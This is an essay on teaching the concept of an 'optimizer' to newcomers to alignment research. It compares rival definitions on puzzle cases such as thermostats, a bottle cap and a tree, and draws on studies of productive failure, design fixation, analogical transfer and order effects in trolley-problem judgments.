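The mentor describes two thermostats, an ordinary one and one that forecasts the temperature for "on" and "off" before choosing. Nadia also hears a definition that is new to her, from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which an optimizer is something that searches through options for those that score well. She correctly predicts that both thermostats are optimizers under her own definition, but only the second is under the new definition.

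Then the mentor tells Nadia about the electrician who wires the heating signal to an air conditioner, and asks which thermostat will still work. She picks the forecasting one, because it "thinks about what will happen". But its forecasts are now wrong, so it freezes the room just as the ordinary one does. This is her most useful mistake of the hour, because it is about what a machine would do rather than what a sentence implied, as her earlier ones were.

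For the last case, the mentor reads Flint's definition aloud and asks whether the universe is an optimizing system, given that it drifts toward maximum disorder. Nadia writes "yes, 8". Flint answers that it isn't, or is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. The mentor asks which word in the definition she overlooked, and she underlines "smaller".

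### The verdicts side by side

The mentor needs to know how each definition handles each case. The table's columns are the counterfactual definition, Flint's definition, a feedback test and the internal-search definition. Each case needs a goal, because a different goal would change most of the verdicts.

| Case, with its goal | Better with it than without it | Moves to a small target despite disturbance | Senses and corrects | Searches inside |
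|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program: win | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Go player with a master behind him: his side wins | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Thermostat: room near 20°C | yes | yes, with heater and room | yes | no |
| Tree: full size | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ball in a valley: reach the bottom | depends what we remove | yes | no | no |
| Bottle cap: water stays in | yes | no | no | no |
| Liver: high bank balance | yes | Flint declines to ask | no, it responds to the blood | no |
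| Natural selection: organisms good at reproducing | yes | in some populations | feedback, but no sensor | yes, without a stored objective |
| Leela's network: win | yes | untested | not within one move | looks ahead and seems to compare some lines |
| Coding agent: tests pass | usually | needs testing | yes | often, in its written attempts |

The four definitions agree outright only on the chess program, so it is a good case to open with, even though Demski puts it last. It shows the learner what the definitions are meant to capture. The bottle cap is almost a clear example of something that isn't an optimizer, since three of the four definitions exclude it.

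Working down a column gives learners practice in applying one definition, and they soon find its odd results. Working along a row also shows them that people who disagree about how to classify the tree may agree about everything it does. The mentor should keep the table out of sight until the learner has filled in a few rows, for the same reason that Ngo moved his link.

### Evidence for letting people struggle first

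Nadia heard the published definitions only after she had made several of her own. Psychologists have tested this order on other subjects.

In *A Time for Telling* (1998), Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford describe three classroom studies with college students learning about memory. Some students examined simplified designs and data from classic experiments, looking for the differences that mattered, and then got a lecture or a text that explained them. About a week later, all the students predicted the results of a new experiment. Students who had analyzed the cases before a lecture made better predictions than those who had summarized a text before the same lecture, and better predictions than those who had analyzed the cases twice and heard no lecture.

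In the last comparison, looking at contrasting cases prepared the students to learn from an explanation but didn't replace it. Mentors who like to answer every question with another question therefore risk withholding an explanation that students need. On this evidence, mentors should present the valley with and without a robot before Flint's definition, and give the definition fairly soon afterward.

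In *Confusion Can Be Beneficial for Learning* (2014), Sidney D'Mello and colleagues tried to confuse learners in two experiments. The learners discussed scientific reasoning with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other or gave wrong opinions. The learners had to decide who was right. They did substantially better on later tests, including tests with new material, but only when the contradictions had confused them.

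This doesn't quite show that confusion caused the learning. The researchers controlled the contradictions but not who became confused, and the confused learners may have been the ones paying attention. A more practical result is that people's own reports of confusion hardly reflected the contradictions. Signs of confusion appeared instead in their answers to the question that immediately followed a contradiction. A mentor who asks "does that make sense?" will therefore learn less than one who asks for a verdict on the tree.

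The broadest evidence comes from *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, a meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) of 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before instruction did better than those who had instruction first, by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). With an effect of that size, the average student in the problems-first group would score higher than about 64% of the other group. In a typical study of Kapur's, students try to invent a measure of how consistent an athlete's scoring is, mostly fail, and then learn about standard deviation.

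The advantage was larger, between 0.37 and 0.58, in studies that closely followed the principles of "productive failure". Kapur developed this method, so he had some stake in the result. Correcting for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87, but such corrections usually lower an estimate, so 0.36 is the safer number.

However, children in second to fifth grade did better with instruction first, and so did people learning general skills rather than the concepts of a particular subject. The first exception hardly matters here, but the second might. "Attractor" and "objective function" are concepts, but testing a definition against cases is a general skill, and the meta-analysis suggests that a mentor should demonstrate it before expecting a learner to do it. For example, before handing Nadia the bottle, the mentor could have spent five minutes showing her how to find counterexamples to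 a definition of "sock".

### Evidence for explaining first

In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made the best-known case against leaving learners to find things out for themselves. We can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A novice uses up that capacity searching for a solution, and may finish the problem without learning anything general from it. A worked example leaves more of that capacity for seeing how the solution works. They argue that this advantage of guidance fades only when learners know enough to guide themselves.

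This could happen with the puzzle cases. A learner who has just met "basin of attraction", "target set" and "perturbation" may have no attention left to consider whether a satellite has them.

Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that problem-based teaching usually involves a lot of guidance, so it isn't what the critics were attacking. Sinha and Kapur's studies also end with instruction. So there are two disputes. One is about whether to explain at all, and the evidence strongly favors explaining. The other is about whether to explain before or after the learner has tried.

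Some experiments on the second question favor explaining first. Greg Ashman, Slava Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) taught primary-school pupils to work out the energy efficiency of light bulbs, which requires keeping several related quantities in mind. The pupils did better when explicit instruction came before the problems. Supporters of Kapur's view can point out that these were young children, and that the meta-analysis also found that young children do better with instruction first.

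A 2015 study by Inga Glogger-Frey and colleagues is harder to dismiss and closer to this subject. Student teachers prepared for a lesson on judging pupils' learning journals by either inventing their own criteria or studying a worked solution. Those who invented criteria were more curious and more aware of what they didn't know, but those who studied the worked solution were better at applying the lesson to new material.

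Inventing criteria for judging journals is a lot like inventing a definition of an optimizer. The result suggests that a mentor shouldn't take a learner's interest as proof that the method is working. Nadia enjoyed her hour, but her mentor should judge the method by how she does with a new case next week.

### When there is no agreed answer

In Kapur's lessons, the teacher eventually writes the formula for standard deviation on the board, and the students can see why it is better than what they invented. The disagreement between D'Mello's two characters also had a right answer. A mentor teaching optimization has no such formula to give. *Defining optimization* says that no formal definition is generally accepted, and the mentor can't look up who is right when Flint and Hubinger disagree about the ball.

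Practicing alignment research in general poses the same problem. According to *Deliberate practice for research*, the correct action is "almost never known ahead of time or even right after". One reader of Ngo's exercises wrote that clarifying concepts alone is slow and provides little feedback.

The first of these suggests practicing components of research that have answers, such as problems in mathematics and physics. The puzzle cases also contain questions with answers, such as whether a thermostat meets the internal-search definition and whether the forecasting thermostat can cope with the air conditioner. Whether we *ought* to call a thermostat an optimizer is a different sort of question. Most of Nadia's predictions were about questions with answers, so the mentor could tell her when she was wrong without pretending to have solved the problem.

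The research on confusion applies fairly well to questions that have correct answers. It gives much less support to the idea that struggling over which definition to adopt helps a learner choose better. A learner could become quick and accurate at filling in the table without getting any better at judging which column to trust.

Mentors can also help with that by saying what each definition is for. Filan wanted to check a controller before running it. Flint wanted to talk about whole systems without first finding an agent inside them. A learner who knows this can judge whether a definition does the job its author wanted, which is easier than judging whether it is correct. Hebbar's problems show that mentors can set open questions without leaving learners to flounder. In one, the learner has a computer with unlimited power and must describe how to fill the universe with as much diamond as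 possible. The learner must also list every difficulty they notice, the ideas that failed, and why they failed. A mentor can comment on this list even if neither of them can solve the problem.

### When to tell, and when to stop

The basic vocabulary should come first. A learner who doesn't know what a search is can't notice that a thermostat lacks one, and learners gain little by rediscovering the term. The DeepMind workbook's program, or the woman choosing her route to work, takes two minutes to explain.

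The disputed definitions can wait until the learner has compared a pair of cases and committed to a one-sentence definition. In the invented session, this took about half an hour and four versions of the sentence. One version may be enough for someone with less background. A programmer who already knows gradient descent can probably try several cases alone, while someone new to objective functions will do better with a worked example.

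A sensible order starts with the chess program and the bottle cap, so that the learner has a fairly clear case at each end. The timer and the thermostat can come next, then the two thermostats, because each pair adds one feature. The ball and the robot follow, and then the tree. The liver and the Go player are mainly for learners who still like the counterfactual definition. Evolution should wait until the learner can distinguish a process from what it produces, and language models should wait until the learner has asked which system we are classifying in a simpler case. This order borrows from Demski and Flint and from experiments on other subjects. A mentor with two groups of learners could easily test it by changing the order for one group and giving both the same new cases at the end.

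Confusion does some good as long as the questions keep changing. Nadia went from "is the tree an optimizer?" to "what do I mean by noticing?" to "do trees have anything like a sensor?", and each question was easier to answer than the one before. She also stopped being certain about the ball once she had a reason to doubt her answer.

Stalling is hard to spot because a stalled learner often keeps busy. One sign is a definition that keeps gaining exceptions, such as "an optimizer is anything that makes a result more likely, except a lid, a wall or a liver." Each exception covers a case the learner has already seen but doesn't help with the next one. Another sign is rewording the definition several times without changing any verdicts. Some learners start guessing what the mentor thinks. "It depends" can be a reasonable answer, since the verdict on the bottle cap does depend on the goal, but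 a learner who is making progress can say what it depends on.

The easiest check is to ask the learner to predict what happens in a new case and say which words in the definition led to the prediction. If the learner has no answer after a few minutes, the mentor can offer a closer pair of cases, as with the cut wire. If that doesn't help, the mentor should explain. Schwartz and Bransford's students gained from their puzzling because someone then explained what they had been looking at.

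Some questions are worth leaving alone for the day. If Nadia and her mentor agree about everything a thermostat does and disagree only about whether to call it an optimizer, another half-hour on thermostats won't help, and they would do better to ask what she needs the word for. If the question has become how trees detect light, she can look that up in a botany book.

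## Does a shared set of examples train judgment or narrow it?

Most of the cases Nadia judged come from essays that other people in the field have read. Filan published the bottle cap and the Go player, and Flint published the tree. She can now join an argument about any of these cases without needing it explained first. She may also have picked up other people's habits of thought along with their examples, and this will be hard to notice if everyone she argues with learned from the same examples.

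### What physics students learn from problems

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that shared examples contain much of what scientists know. In a 1969 postscript, he called them *exemplars*, meaning the solved problems students meet in laboratories, exams and at the ends of textbook chapters.

Physics students often report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly, but can't do the problems. They usually get unstuck by seeing that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration, but a student has to use it differently each time:

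falling stone: mg = m × acceleration downward

pendulum: −mg sin θ = m × acceleration along the arc

Here mg is the weight and θ is the angle of the string. Students learn from working through pendulum problems, not from the law itself, that only part of a pendulum's weight pulls it back along the arc.

Scientists also solve research problems by treating them like problems they already know. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as many tiny pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens' pendulum. The same law, "actual descent equals potential ascent", applies to all three problems. Kuhn thought it would mean almost nothing to someone who hadn't worked on them.

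Kuhn thought that people who have learned from exemplars can see that two situations are alike without being able to say how. A learner who has studied the thermostat may recognize a toilet cistern as the same sort of thing, and only afterward work out that each senses a level and acts to correct it. Someone given only a definition of feedback might not see the resemblance.

Kuhn also explains why it is hard to end an argument about optimizers by agreeing on a definition. People who learned a word from different examples use it differently, and they can't fully list their criteria. He recommends that each side learn to predict what the other would say about a given case, much as a translator would. Shared cases help with this, because a follower of Filan can learn what Flint would say about the cistern without agreeing with him.

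Kuhn thought exemplars were worth passing on because they had survived long use in competition with other ways of seeing. A physicist with the wrong idea about pendulums will make wrong predictions that anyone with a watch can catch, but no measurement could show that Filan was wrong to say a bottle cap isn't an optimizer. The optimization cases help people talk to one another, as Kuhn's exemplars do, but they haven't passed the kind of test that made him trust the exemplars of physics.

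### Seven years of the same cap

The bottle cap makes it quick to compare definitions. A reader who already knows the example learns something about three rival definitions from hearing that the counterfactual definition includes the cap, while Flint's definition and the internal-search definition exclude it.

The same object has done several jobs since Filan wrote about it.

| When | Who | What the cap is for |
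|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Filan | a counterexample to the counterfactual definition |
| 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues | an illustration of an optimized object |
| 2019 | Demski | the bottom of a scale |
| 2020 | Flint | a case that his definition has to explain |
| undated | Dovetail | a counterexample to a different definition |
| December 2025 | a forum commenter | a comparison between an old term and a new one |

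Dovetail's version of the bottle cap example, in *Defining optimization*, concerns the idea that an optimizer is a small addition that greatly reduces the number of states a system could later be in. Water in an open bottle could end up almost anywhere, while water in a capped bottle has to stay inside. Under this idea, adding a cap has the same effect as adding an optimizer.

In the December 2025 discussion, a commenter proposed the term "outcome influencing system" for anything that has preferences and uses its capabilities to move the world toward them. The term would cover people, AI systems and the companies that build them. When someone replied that this sounded like Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process, the commenter used a bottle cap to explain the difference. The commenter wrote that a cap is an optimized object but not an optimizer, because it can't put itself back once somebody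 unscrews it. The commenter still counted it as an outcome influencing system because it makes the water more likely to stay in, and said that "in some sense" it wants to keep the water there.

The commenter uses the bottle cap to settle the matter for the old term and to test the new one. Filan gave little argument in 2018 for saying that a cap isn't an optimizer, and by 2025 the commenter could state it as something readers already accept. The commenter then applies the new definition to the cap and admits that the result is frustratingly broad, but keeps the definition, preferring to include many things and then study how they differ. Another reason, a practical one, is that something can be dangerous without being an optimizer if somebody has optimized it well enough for a dangerous job.

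The bottle cap is a strange test, though. The new term was supposed to make it easier to talk about organizations, and a company would have been a harder case.

People who agree that a bottle cap isn't an optimizer can also have different reasons for thinking so. Three people may exclude it, one because it has no sensor, one because it runs no search and one because it doesn't bring spilled water back. They will then disagree about the thermostat. Filan wrote in his review that his post had not started a fruitful public conversation. It might have come closer if people had argued about why the cap isn't an optimizer rather than whether it is one.

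### Copying the coffee cup

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith published experiments in which designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some designers got only the written problem. Others also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the instructions. The designers who saw the picture tended to repeat its features, including the flaws, even when the instructions told them not to. Jansson and Smith called this *design fixation*.

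*Idea fixation in design* reports that most of the experiments used senior mechanical engineering students and one used professional engineers. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that the effect appeared in four different design problems and that experience didn't prevent it. Smith and other colleagues later found something similar when they asked people to invent toys and imaginary creatures. Later studies have had mixed results, and researchers disagree about the cause. People may unconsciously conform to an example, or the example may just make certain ideas more likely to come to mind.

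The designers were inventing things, whereas a learner mostly judges them, so the experiments apply best to learners who are asked to invent a new puzzle case. Someone who has just discussed a bottle cap may suggest a cork, which tests nothing that the cap didn't. They might also copy less obvious features, such as having one object with one job.

An older experiment by Abraham Luchins is closer to how people judge cases. He gave people a series of problems that could all be solved by one method, then a problem that needed a different, easier method. Many kept trying the old method and missed the easy solution. Similarly, a learner who has explained the cap, the card of directions and the thermostat by asking who designed them may ask the same thing about a market price, although nobody designed it.

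### The general and the surgeon

A learner may also understand an example well but fail to use it. Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a medical problem. A strong ray would destroy a patient's tumor but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

Before they saw the problem, some people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups along different roads. They tended to find the medical solution if the experimenters hinted that they should use the story. Without the hint, only about a fifth found the solution, even though they had just read the story.

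Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, then tried to help people learn more from a single story. They had people summarize it, stated the general principle for them, or drew a diagram. None of this worked very well. People did better with two stories, such as the general's and one about putting out a fire from several directions. They also described what the stories had in common, and according to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), Gick and Holyoak graded these descriptions on three levels, by how much of the shared solution they captured. People who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the new problem, with or without a hint.

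These results probably overstate how well the method works. Catrambone and Holyoak point out that most such studies presented the new problem immediately after the stories, so people could easily have guessed that the two were related. Another pair of researchers found no transfer when they added a delay or changed the setting.

A mentor who shows someone a bottle cap and then explains that an optimized object needn't optimize anything is using roughly the method that failed in 1983. It would be better to add a different-looking second example, such as a standing order that moves £50 into a savings account every month, and ask what the two have in common. A good answer, unlike "they're both useful", is that somebody chose each of them for its result and that neither acts differently when the result is in danger. For example, the standing order will still send £50 even if the owner is about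 to miss the rent.

### Push first or Switch first

People who know a set of examples very well may still judge them inconsistently. Moral philosophers have spent decades on the *trolley problem*. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it would kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people object more to pushing the man.

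Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, presented such cases to philosophers and non-philosophers in different orders. People who saw Push first tended to judge Switch more harshly than those who saw Switch first, apparently to be consistent. The order affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. Schwitzgebel, in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%.

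In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. They added a Drop case, in which the bystander uses a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path, so nobody touches the victim. The table gives the share of people who rated both cases in a pair equally good or bad.

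| Pair | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect of order. Nor did familiarity with the trolley problem, claimed expertise or a settled opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among other philosophers, but that could be due to chance.

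The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. We can therefore be fairly confident that order affects philosophers' verdicts on these cases, but much less confident that it affects the principles they hold.

Expertise may still help with some cases. In a 2021 study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five ways of reframing moral questions. Philosophers were clearly influenced by one of them, and other people by two. The difference came from a story about a shark. Whether the question mentioned the five swimmers who would live or the fisherman who would die affected other people's answers but had no detectable effect on philosophers' answers. In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers granted that this result would no longer be significant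 after correcting for testing several effects at once.

It also doesn't follow that anything can change people's judgments. The title of Knobe's (2025) post, *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, separates two effects that psychologists once took as evidence that minds are unstable.

All of these cases are about right and wrong, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that researchers should also test cases from other areas, such as the philosophy of mind. If order also affects verdicts about optimizers, the verdict on the tree is probably the most likely to change. Few people would change their minds about a bottle cap, but Nadia gave the tree a five out of ten. She had just said yes to the thermostat, which may have made the tree's regrowth look like another kind of correction. A learner who had just said no to the cap and the ball might see the regrowth as only more physics.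 The teaching order suggested earlier, from the chess program and the cap to the tree, could influence the verdict in the same way, and a mentor with only one learner would be unable to tell.

### Two older collections

Trolley problems have been productive because philosophers can change one detail at a time. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, people in the 2015 study rated Push 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Drop and Push both use the victim as a means, so double effect can't explain the difference between them. Physical contact also seems to affect people's ratings, whether or not it should.

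Critics find the cases contrived. The people in them are strangers, the outcomes are certain, and there are only two options, so someone who studies them gets little practice in judging risks, keeping promises or looking for a third option. Defenders reply that the cases are simple on purpose, because we can't see what difference one feature makes if ten others change with it. One reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's post asked whether answers to short written dilemmas predict how anyone would act. Another reader answered that people often fail to do what they think is right, so their actions are not a reliable guide to their moral views either.

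The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised a more specific worry about a case introduced by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her case the side track loops back, so the boxcar would still kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Most moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert the boxcar, and Otsuka suggested that this may be because they first met the case alongside Switch. He taught undergraduates a looping case after one like Push, and in a show of hands, a majority of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the view they defend. Both pieces of evidence are weak, so Otsuka's idea remains a conjecture, but the same worry would apply to people in a field who first learned about optimization from the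 bottle cap example.

Edmund Gettier's cases about knowledge have a different history. In one, Smith correctly believes that the man who will get a job has ten coins in his pocket, but he has inferred this from the false belief that Jones will get it. Philosophers could therefore require that knowledge not depend on a false belief. Alvin Goldman's best-known example, from 1976, seems to get around that requirement. A man driving through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, and he hasn't reasoned from anything false, but many philosophers deny that he knows it.

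This exchange produced much more careful theories, including the view that knowledge depends on how reliably a person forms beliefs. It also led Linda Zagzebski to argue in 1994 that we can construct a Gettier case for any definition of knowledge that adds to true belief a condition that doesn't guarantee truth. Her recipe is to imagine a belief that meets the condition but is false through bad luck, then add good luck that makes it true.

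Critics complain that the search for a definition of knowledge distracted from other questions, such as what it is to understand something, or why we value knowledge more than a lucky guess. Edward Craig proposed starting instead with what the concept is for, and suggested that people need it to pick out good informants. A defender can answer that it took decades of failed attempts to learn how hard knowledge is to define, and that finding a recipe for counterexamples was itself a discovery.

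A similar recipe produces counterexamples to tests of optimization based only on behavior. We take something that searches, record its answers to the problems in the test, and build a device that plays them back. The card of directions and the loop that keeps setting x to 1.41421356 are both devices of this kind. A learner who knows the recipe can make a new case for each new test instead of reusing an old one.

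### A market, a firm and an immune system

The bottle cap, the ball, the thermostat and the tree are all single physical things with one obvious job, and people usually treat whether each is an optimizer as a yes-or-no question. Evolution, the language models that the older essays left out, and other useful systems don't fit this pattern.

Suppose three people each want to buy a loaf and would pay up to £5, £4 and £2. Three bakers could each bake one, at a cost of £1, £3 and £4. If the price is £4.50, all three bakers want to sell but only one person will buy, so the bakers undercut one another. If it is £2.50, two people want a loaf but only one baker will sell, so the buyers bid the price up. The price settles between £3 and £4, with two loaves sold. The buyers value the two loaves at £9 and the bakers spend £4 making them, so the total gain is £5. No other set of sales among these six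 people would produce a larger gain.

The market meets Flint's definition, because the price returns to this range if somebody disturbs it. Every buyer and baker is also searching for a better deal, but none of them is trying to maximize the total gain, and probably none of them could calculate it. It is more useful here to ask who is searching, what each of them is searching for, and why the result happens to be good for the group than to ask whether the market is an optimizer. The answer also shows when the result would stop being good. If the ovens fill the street with smoke, the price will settle in the same place even though the smoke harms the neighbors.

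Firms are a harder case than they look, because a firm's stated objective can differ from the one its managers pursue. Suppose a chain of bakeries says its aim is profit but pays each shop manager a bonus for the number of loaves sold. The managers compare several offers and choose the one that sells the most, even though the chain loses money on every loaf. A reader of the annual report would say the firm searches for profit, while someone watching the managers would say it searches for sales. The internal-search definition needs to specify which of these is the firm's objective. Filan's maze program with the misleading variable names raised a similar problem, but its two errors canceled out, unlike the bakery's.

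The immune system may be the most interesting omission. When a bacterium enters the body, a few of the white blood cells that make antibodies happen to fit it loosely. These cells multiply, and their antibody genes mutate unusually fast. Cells whose antibodies bind the bacterium better are more likely to survive and multiply again, so the fit improves a great deal over a few weeks. This is a selection process inside one animal, and natural selection produced it. A learner who has heard only that evolution made brains and that brains search may be surprised that the same body contains a second search, which involves no planning. Some of the successful cells last for years, so the body can respond to a second infection from memory, like an amortized optimizer. The search can also succeed at the wrong thing, as in hay fever, where the body makes antibodies that bind pollen very well but don't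 help the sufferer.

The usual cases also give learners little practice with things that only look optimized. In a long English text, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* recounts how the linguist George Kingsley Zipf explained this pattern by people's efforts to communicate efficiently. Herbert Simon then produced a similar pattern from a model without any purpose. In Simon's model, the next word is occasionally new but otherwise repeats an earlier one. A word that has already appeared ten times is ten times as likely to come next as a word that has appeared once.

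The essay accepts that both kinds of process probably affect real language, since common words do tend to be short. But it argues that people find explanations based on optimization so satisfying that they stop looking for others. It says anyone who offers such an explanation should show that optimization is happening rather than assume it. A bottle cap gives learners no practice in showing this, because everybody already knows where bottle caps come from.

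### Widening the collection

The easiest remedy is to warn people. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, taught some teams of master's students about design fixation before giving them Jansson and Smith's problems. These teams copied fewer features than the control group (p = 0.025), but the experiment had only 12 teams. Luchins found that telling people "don't be blind" reduced the effect in his experiment by about 55%. Jansson and Smith's instructions to avoid particular flaws didn't help. A mentor can give a warning in one sentence, so it is worth doing, even though it doesn't work reliably.

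A warning could make order effects worse. When a reader suggested telling philosophers about them, Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't know whether people would correct for the order or try even harder to be consistent with their first answer. He thinks this effort to be consistent partly causes the effects.

Asking learners to invent cases works better before they see the published ones. Otherwise, many may just make small changes to those examples, such as replacing the bottle cap with a cork. Learners who start from their own job or hobby will bring in systems the mentor would not have thought of. A nurse might suggest a hospital waiting list, and a gardener might suggest a compost heap. Many of these cases will be poor tests because the learner doesn't yet know which differences matter, but the learner and mentor can improve a case by changing one detail at a time, as philosophers did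 with the trolley problem.

Examples from other subjects would make the collection less narrow, and Gick and Holyoak's results suggest presenting them alongside the familiar ones. Comparing the immune system with natural selection should teach more than either does alone. But people need to understand a system before they can judge it. Most of us know what a bottle cap does, while a learner's verdict on the immune system may only reflect a half-remembered biology lesson. A mentor who knows no immunology can't correct that verdict, so it makes sense to choose subjects that the mentor or the learner knows well.

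Neither of these remedies shows whether the learner's judgment has improved. To test that, a mentor needs to hold back an unfamiliar system until the end, then ask a question about it that has an answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that reflection didn't help, but they suggest that training with feedback might.

Ants would make a good example. They leave a scent trail as they walk and tend to follow the strongest one. If a short path and a long path lead to the same food, ants on the short path get back sooner, so its scent builds up faster and soon nearly all the ants use it. The mentor can explain this and then ask what happens if the short path opens only after the ants have settled on the long one. A learner who thinks "the colony is optimizing for a short route" will predict that the ants switch, while one who asks what each ant responds to may notice that the new path has no scent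 on it. In laboratory experiments with Argentine ants, the colony usually stayed on the long path.

With several learners, the mentor could give half of them the usual cases and the other half a more varied set, then see which group predicts the ants' behavior better. Changing the order of the cases for some learners in each group would show whether order affects their verdicts. The ants will only work for a while, because if enough mentors use them, new learners will have already read about them and somebody will have to find another system.
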